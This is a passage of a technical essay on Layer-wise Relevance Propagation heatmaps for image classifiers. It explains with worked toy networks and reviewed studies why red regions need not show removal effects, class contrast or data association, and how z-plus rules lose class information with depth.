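LRP produces signed relevance scores, usually three for each pixel. The normal first step in turning them into a heatmap is to add up each pixel's red, green and blue scores. Montavon and colleagues do this because they want to know what each pixel contributed, rather than each colour. The sum preserves the total relevance but can hide opposing scores within a pixel. For example, a pixel whose channels have relevances of 3, −2 and −1 sums to zero and looks the same as a pixel with zero relevance in every channel.

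Bach and colleagues scale each heatmap by dividing by its largest absolute value. They warn that if the image contains nothing the classifier recognises, this makes a few weak values look like strong evidence. They found that dividing by the largest value over a whole set of images could give a truer picture of the decision, because strong and weak responses keep their proportions from one heatmap to the next. Binder and colleagues instead divide by the square root of the sum of squared values, because a single extreme pixel can determine the maximum.

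Many plots also drop the sign. An example in the documentation of Zennit, a Python library for LRP and related methods, sums the absolute values of all channels and displays the result in a colour map without negative values. The example uses SmoothGrad, a gradient method, but the same code works on LRP relevances. Other plots clip the values instead, setting those below zero to zero or those above some limit to the limit.

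These choices change how the small network's LRP-0 relevances, (6, −4, −1), appear in a heatmap. Dividing by the largest absolute value gives (1, −0.67, −0.17), shown as one red input and two blue ones. Taking absolute values as well gives (1, 0.67, 0.17), which makes $x_2$ look like the second-best evidence for the class even though it lowered the score. Clipping the negative values instead gives (1, 0, 0). The z-plus rule also gives (1, 0, 0), so a reader who sees only that picture can't tell whether the method produced no negative relevance or the plotting code removed it.

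## What "positive evidence" can mean

Bach and colleagues published a "tabby cat" heatmap in which part of the road beneath the animal is red. A reader may know which propagation rule and colour map produced that red patch without knowing in what sense the road is positive evidence for the class. "Positive evidence" can refer to at least four claims.

The accounting claim is that LRP assigned the road a positive share of the "tabby cat" score, which anyone can check by reading off the relevances. The removal claim is that the score would fall if the road were replaced with something else, such as plain grey. This predicts the network's output on a different image, whereas LRP computes its relevances from the original image alone. The contrast claim is that the road favours "tabby cat" over a named rival, such as "tiger cat", so replacing the road would shrink the margin between the two scores.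 The data claim is that the road carries information about the true label, because roads like this one are more common in photographs of tabby cats than in other photographs. This could be true even if roads had no effect on the network's output.

Sarpong and Commey separate the accounting claim from the removal claim for attribution methods in general. A causal effect is the change in the prediction when someone intervenes on a feature, and they regard confusing attributions with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses.

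### From a red patch to a reason

Few readers of a heatmap stop at the accounting claim. They want to know why the classifier chose the class, and the usual inference runs like this:

1. The region has positive relevance for the class.
2. A region with positive relevance raised the class score, so the score would fall if something neutral replaced the region.
3. The size of the relevance shows the size of the fall, so the reddest regions matter most and regions without relevance hardly matter.
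4. Whatever raised the class score favoured the class over its rivals.
5. Therefore, the region is why the classifier chose the class.

Auditors often add the data claim to the other three, concluding that the region's content is associated with the class in the training data, as a watermark is when it is a shortcut.

Some very small networks show where the inference fails. In the table, the relevances come from LRP-0, and removing an input means setting it to zero. A negative value for the fall means a rise.

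| Class score | Inputs | Removed | Relevance | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3)$ | (2, 1, 1) | $x_1$ | 6 | 3 |
| | | $x_2$ | −4 | −4 |
| | | $x_3$ | −1 | −1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 2 | $x$ | 2 | −2 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | (3, 2.9) | $x_1$ | 3 | 0.1 |
| | | $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| | | both | 3 | 3 |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ | (1, 1) | $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
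| | | both | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | (−1, −2) | $x_1$ | −1 | −1 |
| | | $x_2$ | 2 | 2 |

The network at the top is the three-input example used earlier to compare the rules. Its relevances all have the right signs, and the amounts are right for $x_2$ and $x_3$. The relevance of $x_1$ is too large because lowering $x_1$ from 2 to 1 switches off the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and lowering it further changes nothing. LRP-0 multiplies the slope of 3 at the original input by the full distance of 2 to zero, as if the neuron stayed active the whole way. So premise 2 holds in this network, but premise 3 doesn't.

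Premise 2 also fails in the one-input network. At $x = 2$, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ outputs 2 and the other neuron is inactive. LRP-0 conserves the score exactly and assigns all of it to $x$. But setting $x$ to 0 activates the other neuron, which has a larger weight, and the score doubles from 2 to 4. An inactive neuron receives no relevance, so a heatmap doesn't show what that neuron would do if the pixel changed. Setting $x$ to 1 instead would lower the score from 2 to 1, so whether the pixel "raised the score" depends on which value we compare it with.

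Other rules can break premise 2 more easily. The rule for bounded inputs, for example, can give positive relevance to a pixel that lowered a neuron's sum. With the z-plus rule, even the sign of the whole heatmap can be arbitrary. In *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, Nam and Lee (2022) object that most propagation rules normalise the contributions in each layer. The size of the score then doesn't affect how the rule divides it, and a negative score only reverses every sign.

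The classifier's scores are 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox. If we subtract 5 from every score by changing the last layer's biases, the probabilities stay the same, but the cat score becomes −1. The z-plus heatmap for "cat" then changes from entirely red to entirely blue. An LRP-0 heatmap doesn't change, because the biases absorb the whole difference. Bassi and colleagues avoid the problem by starting the z-plus rule from the sum of the positive contributions to the logit instead of from the logit itself.

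### Redundancy and saturation

The score $\max(3, 2.9)$ could come from two patches of fur, either of which is enough to activate a fur detector. If LRP follows Bach and colleagues' treatment of max-pooling, the stronger patch receives all the relevance, 3. But removing that patch lowers the score by only 0.1, because the weaker patch's 2.9 becomes the maximum. The relevance of 3 matches the effect of removing both patches, which takes the score to zero, but greatly overstates the effect of removing the stronger patch alone.

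Montavon's alternative treats max-pooling as average pooling. It divides the 3 in proportion to the inputs, giving the patches 1.53 and 1.47. This looks fairer, and it is close to the Shapley values, 1.55 and 1.45, which average the effect of adding each patch over both possible orders. But no division of the 3 can match the effects of removing each patch alone, because those effects are 0.1 and 0, and the shares must add up to 3, the effect of removing both.

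This failure of premise 3 doesn't show that the stronger patch was irrelevant. When either of two patches would have been enough for the decision, it is natural to call both reasons for it, even though removing either one alone would not change it. For example, if an auditor covers one of two watermarks and the score barely moves, the network may still be using watermarks.

Saturation can hide evidence completely. For two pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$, the score $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ grows with $x_1 + x_2$ until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At (1, 1), the hidden neuron is off, the gradient is zero, and the whole score comes from the output bias. Both pixels receive zero relevance, so the heatmap is blank. Removing either pixel alone leaves the score at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0.

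Sarpong and Commey describe two relevant axioms. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the predictions for the input and for a baseline. Sensitivity requires any feature that changes the prediction to receive a nonzero attribution. With zeros as the baseline, LRP-0 violates completeness at (1, 1), where the difference is 1 but the relevances add up to 0. It violates sensitivity at (2, 0), where $x_1$ alone accounts for the score but receives zero relevance.

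Bach and colleagues mention the option of spreading the biases over the inputs, which would give each input 0.5 at (1, 1). But this divides each bias equally, so an input with a weight of zero would also receive a share. Without a correction of this kind, the part of premise 3 about regions without relevance is unreliable, because an uncoloured background may be one that the network does not use or one whose effect has levelled off.

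### Evidence from what is missing

A missing stroke can be evidence, as with the open top of the handwritten 4 that was red for "4" and blue for "9". Bach and colleagues describe a similar pair of heatmaps for a handwritten 3. The middle horizontal stroke is positive for both "3" and "8". The blank area on the left is positive for "3" but negative for "8", because an 8 would have connecting strokes there. They found the same pattern across several networks and several examples of the digit.

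The middle stroke shows why premise 4 fails. It is positive for both classes, so its colour in the heatmap for "3" doesn't show whether it favours a 3 over an 8. The blank area on the left does distinguish them, but a reader who sees only the heatmap for the winning class can't tell, because the area is just as red as other positive regions. Contrastive methods are meant to address this by explaining the difference between two class scores.

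A blank region is already blank, so "removing" it as evidence means drawing in the missing stroke. When Bach and colleagues turned the highest-scoring blank pixels black, the score for the true class fell quickly and the 3s came to resemble 8s. The absence of those strokes was therefore evidence in both the removal sense and the accounting sense, at least for these digits and this replacement.

Whether a heatmap shows such evidence also depends on how the image is coded. Suppose a classifier's score is $1 - x$, where $x$ is 0 for a blank pixel and 1 for ink. For a blank pixel the score is 1, the pixel's relevance is 0 and the bias accounts for the whole score. If blank is instead coded as −1 and ink as 1, the same score becomes $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 x'$, where $x'$ is the new pixel value, and the blank pixel has a relevance of 0.5. The heatmap now shows the pixel in red, where before it was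 colourless, even though the classifier gives every image the same score under both codings and drawing ink on the pixel still lowers the score from 1 to 0.

For these reasons a heatmap is not an object mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. A classifier can rely on pixels outside the object and treat pixels inside it as evidence against the class. Bach and colleagues found that, for an older type of classifier trained on photographs, blue sky seemed to support "aeroplane", while the aeroplane's tail consistently received negative relevance. In heatmaps for "person", faces and hands scored highly, but hair alone did not. They chose not to judge their digit heatmaps by whether the red fell on the digit, because that test would count the open top of the 4 as an error even though the network responds to it.

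### Suppressor variables

Even if a region has a real effect on the score and that effect favours the class, its content may have no association with the class in the data. Suppose that the objects of one class are brighter than those of the other, and that the room's lighting also varies from photograph to photograph. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of the object and $x_2$ the brightness of the wall behind it:

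$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}.$$

The signal is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and the noise is the lighting, which is independent of the class. A classifier with the score $x_1 - x_2$ cancels the lighting and recovers the label perfectly. In a dark room with signal 1 and noise −2, the object's input $x_1$ is −1, the wall's input $x_2$ is −2, and the score is 1. LRP-0 gives the object a relevance of −1 and the wall a relevance of 2. The heatmap therefore shows the wall in red and the object in blue, although the wall's brightness alone predicts the class no better than chance.

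Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) use this two-feature problem in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, following earlier work by Haufe. A removal test doesn't detect the suppressor, because setting the wall's brightness to zero lowers the score from 1 to −1.

Wilming and Kieslich's paper derives a similar result for pixel flipping, in which one removes a feature, here by setting its weight to zero, and measures how much worse the classifier performs. In its version of the problem, the two features have separate but correlated noise. If the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, its formulas give an increase in squared error of 1.02 for the informative feature and 0.25 for the suppressor. Ignoring all but the highest-scoring features wouldn't reliably help, since a suppressor's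 weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) tested LRP in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. Klaus-Robert Müller, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote the original LRP paper. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. The signal occupied the upper left and lower left corners, and a strong noise pattern occupied the upper left and upper right, so the upper right contained no information about the class. With the strongest signal, linear classifiers reached nearly perfect accuracy. Both versions of LRP tested, LRP-0 and LRP-alpha-beta with alpha 2 and beta 1, still gave the upper right corner substantial relevance, about as much as the upper left.

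They took absolute values before averaging the heatmaps, so the result shows that LRP highlighted the noise, but not how often the noise was red. In the example with the wall, the relevance of $x_2$ equals the noise with its sign reversed, so the wall is red in dark rooms and blue in bright ones.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) build a general criticism on such cases in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They define the statistical association property, which an attribution method has if a nonzero importance for a feature always implies that the feature is statistically associated with the target:

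$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y .$$

LRP lacks this property, as do gradients and several other popular methods. Haufe and colleagues argue that people assume a method has it whenever they use a heatmap to check a model, look for scientific discoveries or decide where to intervene. For instance, a protected attribute such as sex may get high importance in a hiring model because the model exploits the attribute, or because the model uses it to remove its influence from another feature. Attribution alone can't distinguish these two cases, which call for opposite responses.

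One reply is that LRP is supposed to explain the model, and this model does subtract the brightness of the wall. *Scrutinizing XAI* distinguishes the features that influence a model from those associated with the target, and counts the suppressor among the influential ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between these aims depends on the purpose of the explanation. It compares interventional Shapley values, which replace missing features without regard to those that remain, with observational ones, which account for correlations between features. For applicants who wanted to know why a model made its prediction, interventional values were the better guide to changing that prediction. In a scientific problem with a sparse model, observational values identified more of the features that truly mattered.

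The reply defends LRP's accounting but requires giving up the claim about the data. Observational Shapley values wouldn't recover that claim either, because they still credit the suppressor, as the 2023 analysis by Wilming and colleagues shows. In the dark room, with normally distributed noise of mean 0 and variance 4, the wall's value is 0.62 and the object's is 0.38.

Even as a claim about the model, "the wall raised the score" is true only for an image edit that changes the wall but not the object. Haufe and colleagues note, for an almost identical example, that intervening on the suppressor in the real world wouldn't change the model's output. If someone turns up the lights, the wall and the object brighten equally, and the score stays the same.

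However, the statistical association property is too strict as a definition of evidence. Suppose an image belongs to a class if two marks have the same colour, and each mark is independently black or white with equal probability. Neither mark is associated with the class on its own, but together they determine it. Any sensible explanation should credit both marks, but the property rules out crediting either.

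The wall's brightness is evidence in the ordinary sense of the word, just as a thermometer's known error is evidence about whether a patient has a fever. Someone who knew only that the object's brightness was −1 would guess the wrong class, and learning that the wall's brightness was −2 would correct the guess. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the suppressor depends on the label once the other feature is known, and that they define importance one feature at a time. It would be a mistake to conclude from a wall marked red in the heatmap that dark walls go with the class.

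An auditor needs labelled images as well as a heatmap to check for that association. For a red watermark, the auditor can check whether it is more common in one class than in the others. Haufe's Pattern method automates a similar check for linear models by computing the covariance between each feature and the model's output. It gives the wall zero, but it would also give zero to both marks in the matching problem. Haufe and colleagues report that extensions to non-linear models have done well in benchmarks, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) is part of this work. Photographs are harder than the 8 × 8 images because a cat's ear appears at different pixels in different photographs.

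### What people learn from LRP heatmaps

If a heatmap shows people what a classifier relies on, it should help them predict its answers on new images. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this with 64 participants who had technical backgrounds. They adapted VGG16 to recognise 20 kinds of object in photographs, and deliberately left its accuracy below the best available so that there would be errors to predict. They made the heatmaps with LRP-alpha-beta (alpha 2, beta 1).

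Each participant saw 14 new images, seven for "cat" and seven for "horse", and had to say whether the network would detect the animal. Each new image appeared alongside 12 similar images with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these 12 examples, but never for the new image. Independently of this, half saw the network's highest class scores for each example. Participants received £8, plus £0.50 for every correct answer.

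Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction out of 14. Seeing the class scores made no significant difference, and neither heatmaps nor scores changed how confident people were. The network had detected the animal in ten of the 14 images, six times correctly and four times falsely. Anyone who answered "yes" every time would therefore have scored 71%, although participants had no way of knowing this.

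People were much better at predicting the network's successes than its failures. Across all conditions, they predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses when discussing participants who saw heatmaps. If these figures describe only that group, which fits the overall averages, the heatmaps helped mostly with misses, and the group without them would have predicted only about 30% of those. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about the separate outcomes, partly because it included no images in which the network correctly reported no animal.

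The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people believed the network was using. Participants also listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. Among those who saw heatmaps, 83.9% of the listed features were things a heatmap could highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline. Among those who didn't, it was 54.6%, and these participants mentioned the background or colours more often. The study didn't test whether the network depended on the features people named. So the heatmaps persuaded participants to accept the usual inference that red regions show the network's reasons, but only slightly improved their predictions of what the network would do.

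Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several explanations for the small advantage. A heatmap doesn't show how much the score would fall if a feature were absent, or whether two features interact. It can't assign properties such as contrast or lighting to particular pixels, and it may draw attention away from these properties. When the network missed an animal, the heatmap usually highlighted very little. Unlike the gap in a handwritten 4, the missing evidence for a cat that the network fails to find has no definite place in the photograph.

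## Whether positive relevance speaks for the named class

The z-plus rule can give positive relevance to an input that lowered the class score. Two inputs and two hidden neurons are enough for an example. Let the score be

$$S = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$$

and let the inputs be (1, 2). The hidden neurons output 3 and 1, so the score is 9 − 4 = 5. In the top layer, the z-plus rule ignores the negative contribution and passes all 5 to the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$. One third of that neuron's sum comes from $x_1$, which therefore receives about 1.67, while $x_2$ receives 3.33. Both inputs are red. But setting $x_1$ to 0 raises the score from 5 to 6.

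LRP-0 gets this right. It gives the hidden neurons 9 and −4, so $x_1$ receives 3 from one and −4 from the other, a total of −1, and $x_2$ receives 6. These happen to be the exact removal effects in this network. With LRP-gamma in both layers, the relevance of $x_1$ is

$$R_1 = \frac{5\,(3\gamma - 1)}{9\gamma + 5} ,$$

which is −0.17 at the common setting of $\gamma = 0.25$ and 0.71 at $\gamma = 1$. The colour of $x_1$ changes from blue to red when $\gamma$ passes one third, although the network and the image stay the same.

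The sign is wrong because the z-plus rule dropped the neuron in the top layer. The problem can be much worse in a deep network, because the heatmap may hardly depend on which class we ask about.

### How the class can drop out of the map

For a given image, a propagation rule divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in fixed shares. The shares between two neighbouring layers form a matrix $Z$, with one column for each upper neuron and one row for each lower neuron. Let $v$ hold the starting relevances at the output, with the class score in one place and zeros elsewhere. The heatmap is then

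$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v ,$$

where $Z_1$ belongs to the layer next to the pixels. The choice of class enters only through $v$, and the matrices are the same for every class.

With the z-plus rule, no entry of these matrices is negative and each column adds up to 1. Multiplying by such a matrix averages, and repeated averaging removes differences. Suppose that every layer has two neurons, A and B. Upper neuron A passes 70% of its relevance to lower neuron A and 30% to lower neuron B, while upper neuron B passes on 40% and 60%. One class starts with all its relevance on A, and another with all of it on B:

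| Layers passed | Share on A, class that starts on A | Share on A, class that starts on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.570 |

The gap between the classes shrinks to 30% of its size in every layer. Negative shares, which LRP-0 allows, can widen it instead. If neuron A passed on 200% and −100%, and neuron B −50% and 150%, the gap would grow by a factor of 2.5 in every layer.

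Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove a general version of this. Take an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit. Unless the limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles to each other, the product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form

$$\bar C = c\,\gamma^{T}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \bar C v = (\gamma^{T} v)\, c .$$

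(This $\gamma$ is a vector and is unrelated to LRP-gamma.) For any $v$, the result is a multiple of the vector $c$, so the last layers can only scale the heatmap or reverse all its signs.

The proof follows the angles between the columns of the product. Each new column is a sum of old columns with non-negative weights, so it lies somewhere between them, as a mixture of two colours lies between the two. Let $s_n$ be the cosine of the largest angle between any two columns after $n$ matrices. If $u_i$ are the old columns scaled to length 1, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the weights that produce the two new columns furthest apart, then

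$$s_{n+1} \;\ge\; \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, \langle u_i, u_j\rangle}{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)\left(\sum_j b_j\right)} \;\ge\; s_n .$$

The cosine therefore never decreases, and since it can't exceed 1, it must converge. Sixt and colleagues then show that if it converged to a value below 1, further matrices would keep raising it by at least a fixed factor, which is a contradiction. This last step fails in the excluded cases. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if the two upper neurons share no inputs, and then no mixing takes place between them.

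Under the z-plus rule, the columns of each matrix add up to 1, so the columns of the product do too, and in the limit they all equal the same $c$. The heatmap is then the class score times $c$. The pattern $c$ still depends on the image, because the shares depend on which neurons are active and how strongly. Such a heatmap can therefore trace the outline of a cat closely while containing no information about the class "cat".

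Real networks have a finite number of layers, and convolutional layers come close to the excluded case because neurons at distant positions share no inputs. With one-pixel kernels, columns converge only within each position. Overlapping kernels also mix neighbouring positions, but more slowly than fully connected layers do. In a simulation, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random non-negative matrices of the same sizes as VGG-16's layers, with every kernel reduced to one pixel. After seven multiplications, the columns were identical to within rounding error. How far the columns converge in a trained network has to be measured.

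### The same picture for a cat and a dog

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs, along with a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images. In one example, they compared VGG-16's z-plus heatmaps of the same photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After both maps were rescaled to between 0 and 1, the absolute differences between them added up to 0.000371.

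A broader comparison used two heatmaps per image, one for the true class and one for a randomly chosen class, and measured their similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. SSIM was very close to 1 for the rules that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods.

They also replaced the relevances in an upper layer with random numbers, propagated two such vectors down, and recorded the cosine of the angle between them in every layer. If the vectors end up parallel, the differences between them have been lost. With five random vectors for each image, nearly every modified rule reached a cosine of at least 0.99. In the small six-layer network, the median for the z-plus rule was within a millionth of 1.

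LRP-0 did not converge, as expected, since it equals gradient times input. LRP-alpha-beta with alpha 2 and beta 1 did converge, although its matrices contain negative entries and the theorem doesn't cover it. With alpha 5 and beta 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the heatmaps were noisier. The only other modified rule that did not converge was DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that propagates differences from a reference image. In DeepLIFT, relevance can change sign as it is propagated back towards the input. When Sixt and colleagues prevented these sign changes, DeepLIFT converged as well, which is good evidence that the changes had been preventing convergence.

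In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had already computed heatmaps on AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, using the z-plus rule above the first layer. They found that the maps for the three highest-scoring classes and a random group of ten others were almost identical. They argued that the forward pass determines which neurons are active and which inputs max-pooling selects, so the same neurons receive relevance for every class.

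That is true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because inactive neurons also receive nothing under LRP-0, and LRP-0 heatmaps for different classes can still differ in the size and sign of every value. The active neurons determine where relevance can go, and the averaging explains why it is distributed among them in the same proportions for each class. Sixt and colleagues reject Gu's explanation in favor of their own, which their measurements support.

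The problem was not widely noticed, partly because most photographs in the standard datasets show one labelled object. In such photographs, a heatmap that highlights whatever object is present looks like a correct explanation of the right class.

### Explaining a difference between classes

Gu and colleagues' remedy was to subtract a second heatmap. Their method, contrastive LRP, computes the usual map $R$ for the chosen class and another map $R_{\mathrm{dual}}$ for its opposite, starting from the same total relevance. It keeps only the positive part of the difference:

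$$R_{\mathrm{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\mathrm{dual}}) .$$

They tried two definitions of the opposite. The first spreads the class score evenly over all the other classes. The second keeps the class but reverses the sign of its last-layer weights, so the neurons that counted against it now receive the relevance.

Reversing the signs of the weights corrects the example at the start of this section. The weights 3 and −4 become −3 and 4, so the z-plus rule assigns all 5 units of relevance to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and hence to $x_1$. Subtracting (5, 0) from (1.67, 3.33) gives (−3.33, 3.33), and clipping negative values to zero leaves (0, 3.33). The input that lowered the score is no longer red, but clipping also removes the negative value that showed it counted against the class.

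In photographs with zebras and elephants, ordinary LRP highlighted both animals for either class, and contrastive LRP picked out the right one. Gu and colleagues then used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images to measure the effect of the most relevant point. They replaced a 9 × 9 patch around the highest value in each heatmap with average pixel values and recorded the fall in the true class's score:

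| Patch chosen by | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Contrastive LRP found a more influential patch than LRP on AlexNet, but the gain on VGG16 was small. Gu and colleagues present the larger falls in the true class's score as a sign that the maps discriminate better between classes, but the test doesn't show this because it records no other class's score. A patch that supported the true class and all its rivals equally would lower the true class's score just as much. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, did best on VGG16, although Gu and colleagues list it among the methods that don't distinguish classes.

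Subtracting one map from the other also can't restore differences that the lower layers have averaged away. If both maps have fully converged and start from the same total, their difference is zero. In practice convergence is incomplete, and the usual rescaling for display shows the small remaining difference at full colour. Sixt and colleagues say that contrastive LRP leaves the underlying problem unsolved, and Gu and colleagues concede that its heatmaps for similar classes remain similar.

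Propagation can also start from a margin, which names one rival instead of opposing the class to everything else. Since the last layer is linear, the margin of cat over dog is the output of a neuron whose weights are the cat weights minus the dog weights. Suppose two hidden neurons output $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 2$, and

$$S_{\mathrm{cat}} = 2h_1 + h_2 = 4, \qquad S_{\mathrm{dog}} = 3h_1 = 3, \qquad S_{\mathrm{cat}} - S_{\mathrm{dog}} = -h_1 + h_2 = 1 .$$

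Under LRP-0, $h_1$ has a relevance of 2 for the cat score and −1 for the margin. Both values are correct, because removing $h_1$ lowers the cat score from 4 to 2 and the dog score from 3 to 0, so the margin grows from 1 to 2. A pixel that acts through $h_1$ is therefore red in the cat heatmap even though it favours the dog.

With LRP-0 in the last layer, the margin's heatmap equals the cat heatmap minus the dog heatmap, because the lower layers pass relevance on in fixed shares. Anything the hidden neurons add equally to both scores cancels. Using the margin doesn't help if the lower layers have converged, because the heatmap is then the total relevance times $c$. A margin of 1 therefore gives a fainter version of the heatmap for a cat score of 4, and the two are identical after rescaling.

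### Rules that change with depth

Class information enters at the output layer, so using LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon in the last layers and other rules in earlier ones should help preserve it. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) point out that this composite strategy had spread among LRP users because its heatmaps looked better, and set out to measure whether they were better.

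The experiments used photographs in which people had drawn a box around each object, and measured the share of all positive relevance that fell inside the box for the explained class. The networks were VGG-16 on ImageNet and CaffeNet on about 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC, which often contain objects of several classes. The composite versions here use a form of LRP-alpha-beta in the convolutional layers. In the layer next to the pixels, the "flat" rule in the top row of the table spreads each neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs. "Small" refers to boxes that cover at most a quarter of the image.

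| Rules | VOC, all | VOC, small | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, alpha 2, beta 1, flat at the pixels | 0.532 | 0.307 | 0.714 | 0.397 |
| Composite, z-plus | 0.539 | 0.306 | 0.690 | 0.347 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 | 0.236 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 throughout | 0.452 | 0.205 | 0.706 | 0.332 |
| z-plus throughout | 0.403 | 0.163 | 0.699 | 0.306 |
| Relevance spread evenly over the image | 0.322 | 0.100 | 0.547 | 0.128 |

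On VOC, both composites beat every uniform rule, and the z-plus rule applied throughout the network came last, as expected of a class-insensitive rule on images with several classes. On ImageNet the same rule scores reasonably well, and over all boxes it beats the z-plus composite, 0.699 to 0.690. Kohlbrenner and colleagues write that composites consistently outperform the other methods. Their results on VOC and on small objects support this claim much better than their other results do.

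The measure treats a heatmap as an object mask, but a heatmap need not be one. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that painting over the object boxes lowered the class scores more sharply than painting over the background, so on average the networks relied mainly on the objects, though not necessarily in every image.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, avoid boxes by putting four photographs of different classes together in a 2 × 2 grid. They chose photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. For each class, the localisation score is the positive relevance in that class's tile divided by the positive relevance in the whole grid:

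$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{tile } i} R_p^+}{\sum_{p \in \text{grid}} R_p^+} .$$

A perfect heatmap scores 1, and one that spreads relevance evenly scores 0.25. On VGG19 and ResNet152, most gradient-based methods did poorly at the pixel level, with positive values nearly as likely outside the correct tile as inside it. Composite LRP, which uses LRP-epsilon in the fully connected layers and z-plus in the convolutional layers, did better than any other method.

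Rao and colleagues repeated the test with LRP-gamma in the convolutional layers. The pixel-level heatmaps localised poorly for values of $\gamma$ up to 0.01 but well for higher values, and the z-plus rule also did well. They attribute this success to the last convolutional layer, where LRP-epsilon already separates the tiles well. If the convolutions pass relevance only along positive contributions, the signs of the relevance in that layer carry down to the pixels, so the lower layers can do little to worsen the result. The heatmap also explains little about those lower layers, because it omits their negative contributions.

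The matrix notation makes this exact for the z-plus rule. A pixel's relevance is a weighted sum of the relevances in the last convolutional layer, and no weight is negative. A pixel that feeds only positive neurons can therefore never be blue, even if it held all of them back. To see this in the example, add one more layer on top, so that the class score is

$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)\big) .$$

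A composite that used LRP-0 only in the top layer would have corrected the relevance scores for the original network. In this network, it again gives $x_1$ a relevance of 1.67 because the negative contribution is one layer lower.

Sixt and colleagues had also examined composites, with less favourable results. On VGG-16, randomising the network's weights mostly made whole areas of the heatmaps stronger or weaker and left the fine structure the same. On ResNet-50, they found that the composite still converged across the whole image. This seems to contradict the good grid scores for ResNet152. The difference may be because the grids are twice as wide and high as a normal input. The last feature map is then 14 × 14 positions instead of 7 × 7, so relevance can converge within a tile without mixing much between tiles. If so, a composite heatmap may show roughly which part of the image favours the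 class but not which details within that part do.

Relevance outside the correct tile of a grid isn't always an error. In one example, two tiles contained different breeds of dog, and covering one dog changed the other breed's score, so the heatmap was correct to place relevance on both. Rao and colleagues built a stricter version, called DiFull, in which each tile has its own classification head and the connections from all other tiles are set to zero. Relevance outside the correct tile is then certainly an error. LRP passed almost perfectly, while Grad-CAM highlighted a second photograph of the same class that could not have affected the score. Rao and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient, because the test can't check anything inside the tile.

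LRP's pass also depends on how the network comes to ignore a tile. A zero weight carries no relevance under the z-plus rule, but two paths that cancel each other do. For inputs that are never negative,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) = x_1 ,$$

so $x_2$ has no influence on the result. At (1, 2) the score is 1, and the z-plus rule gives 0.33 to $x_1$ and 0.67 to $x_2$. If we wrote the same function as a single neuron that copies $x_1$, the rule would give $x_2$ nothing. Rao and colleagues warn of this in general terms: networks that compute the same function can have very different LRP heatmaps, and pixels without any influence can receive high relevance.

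### Randomising the weights

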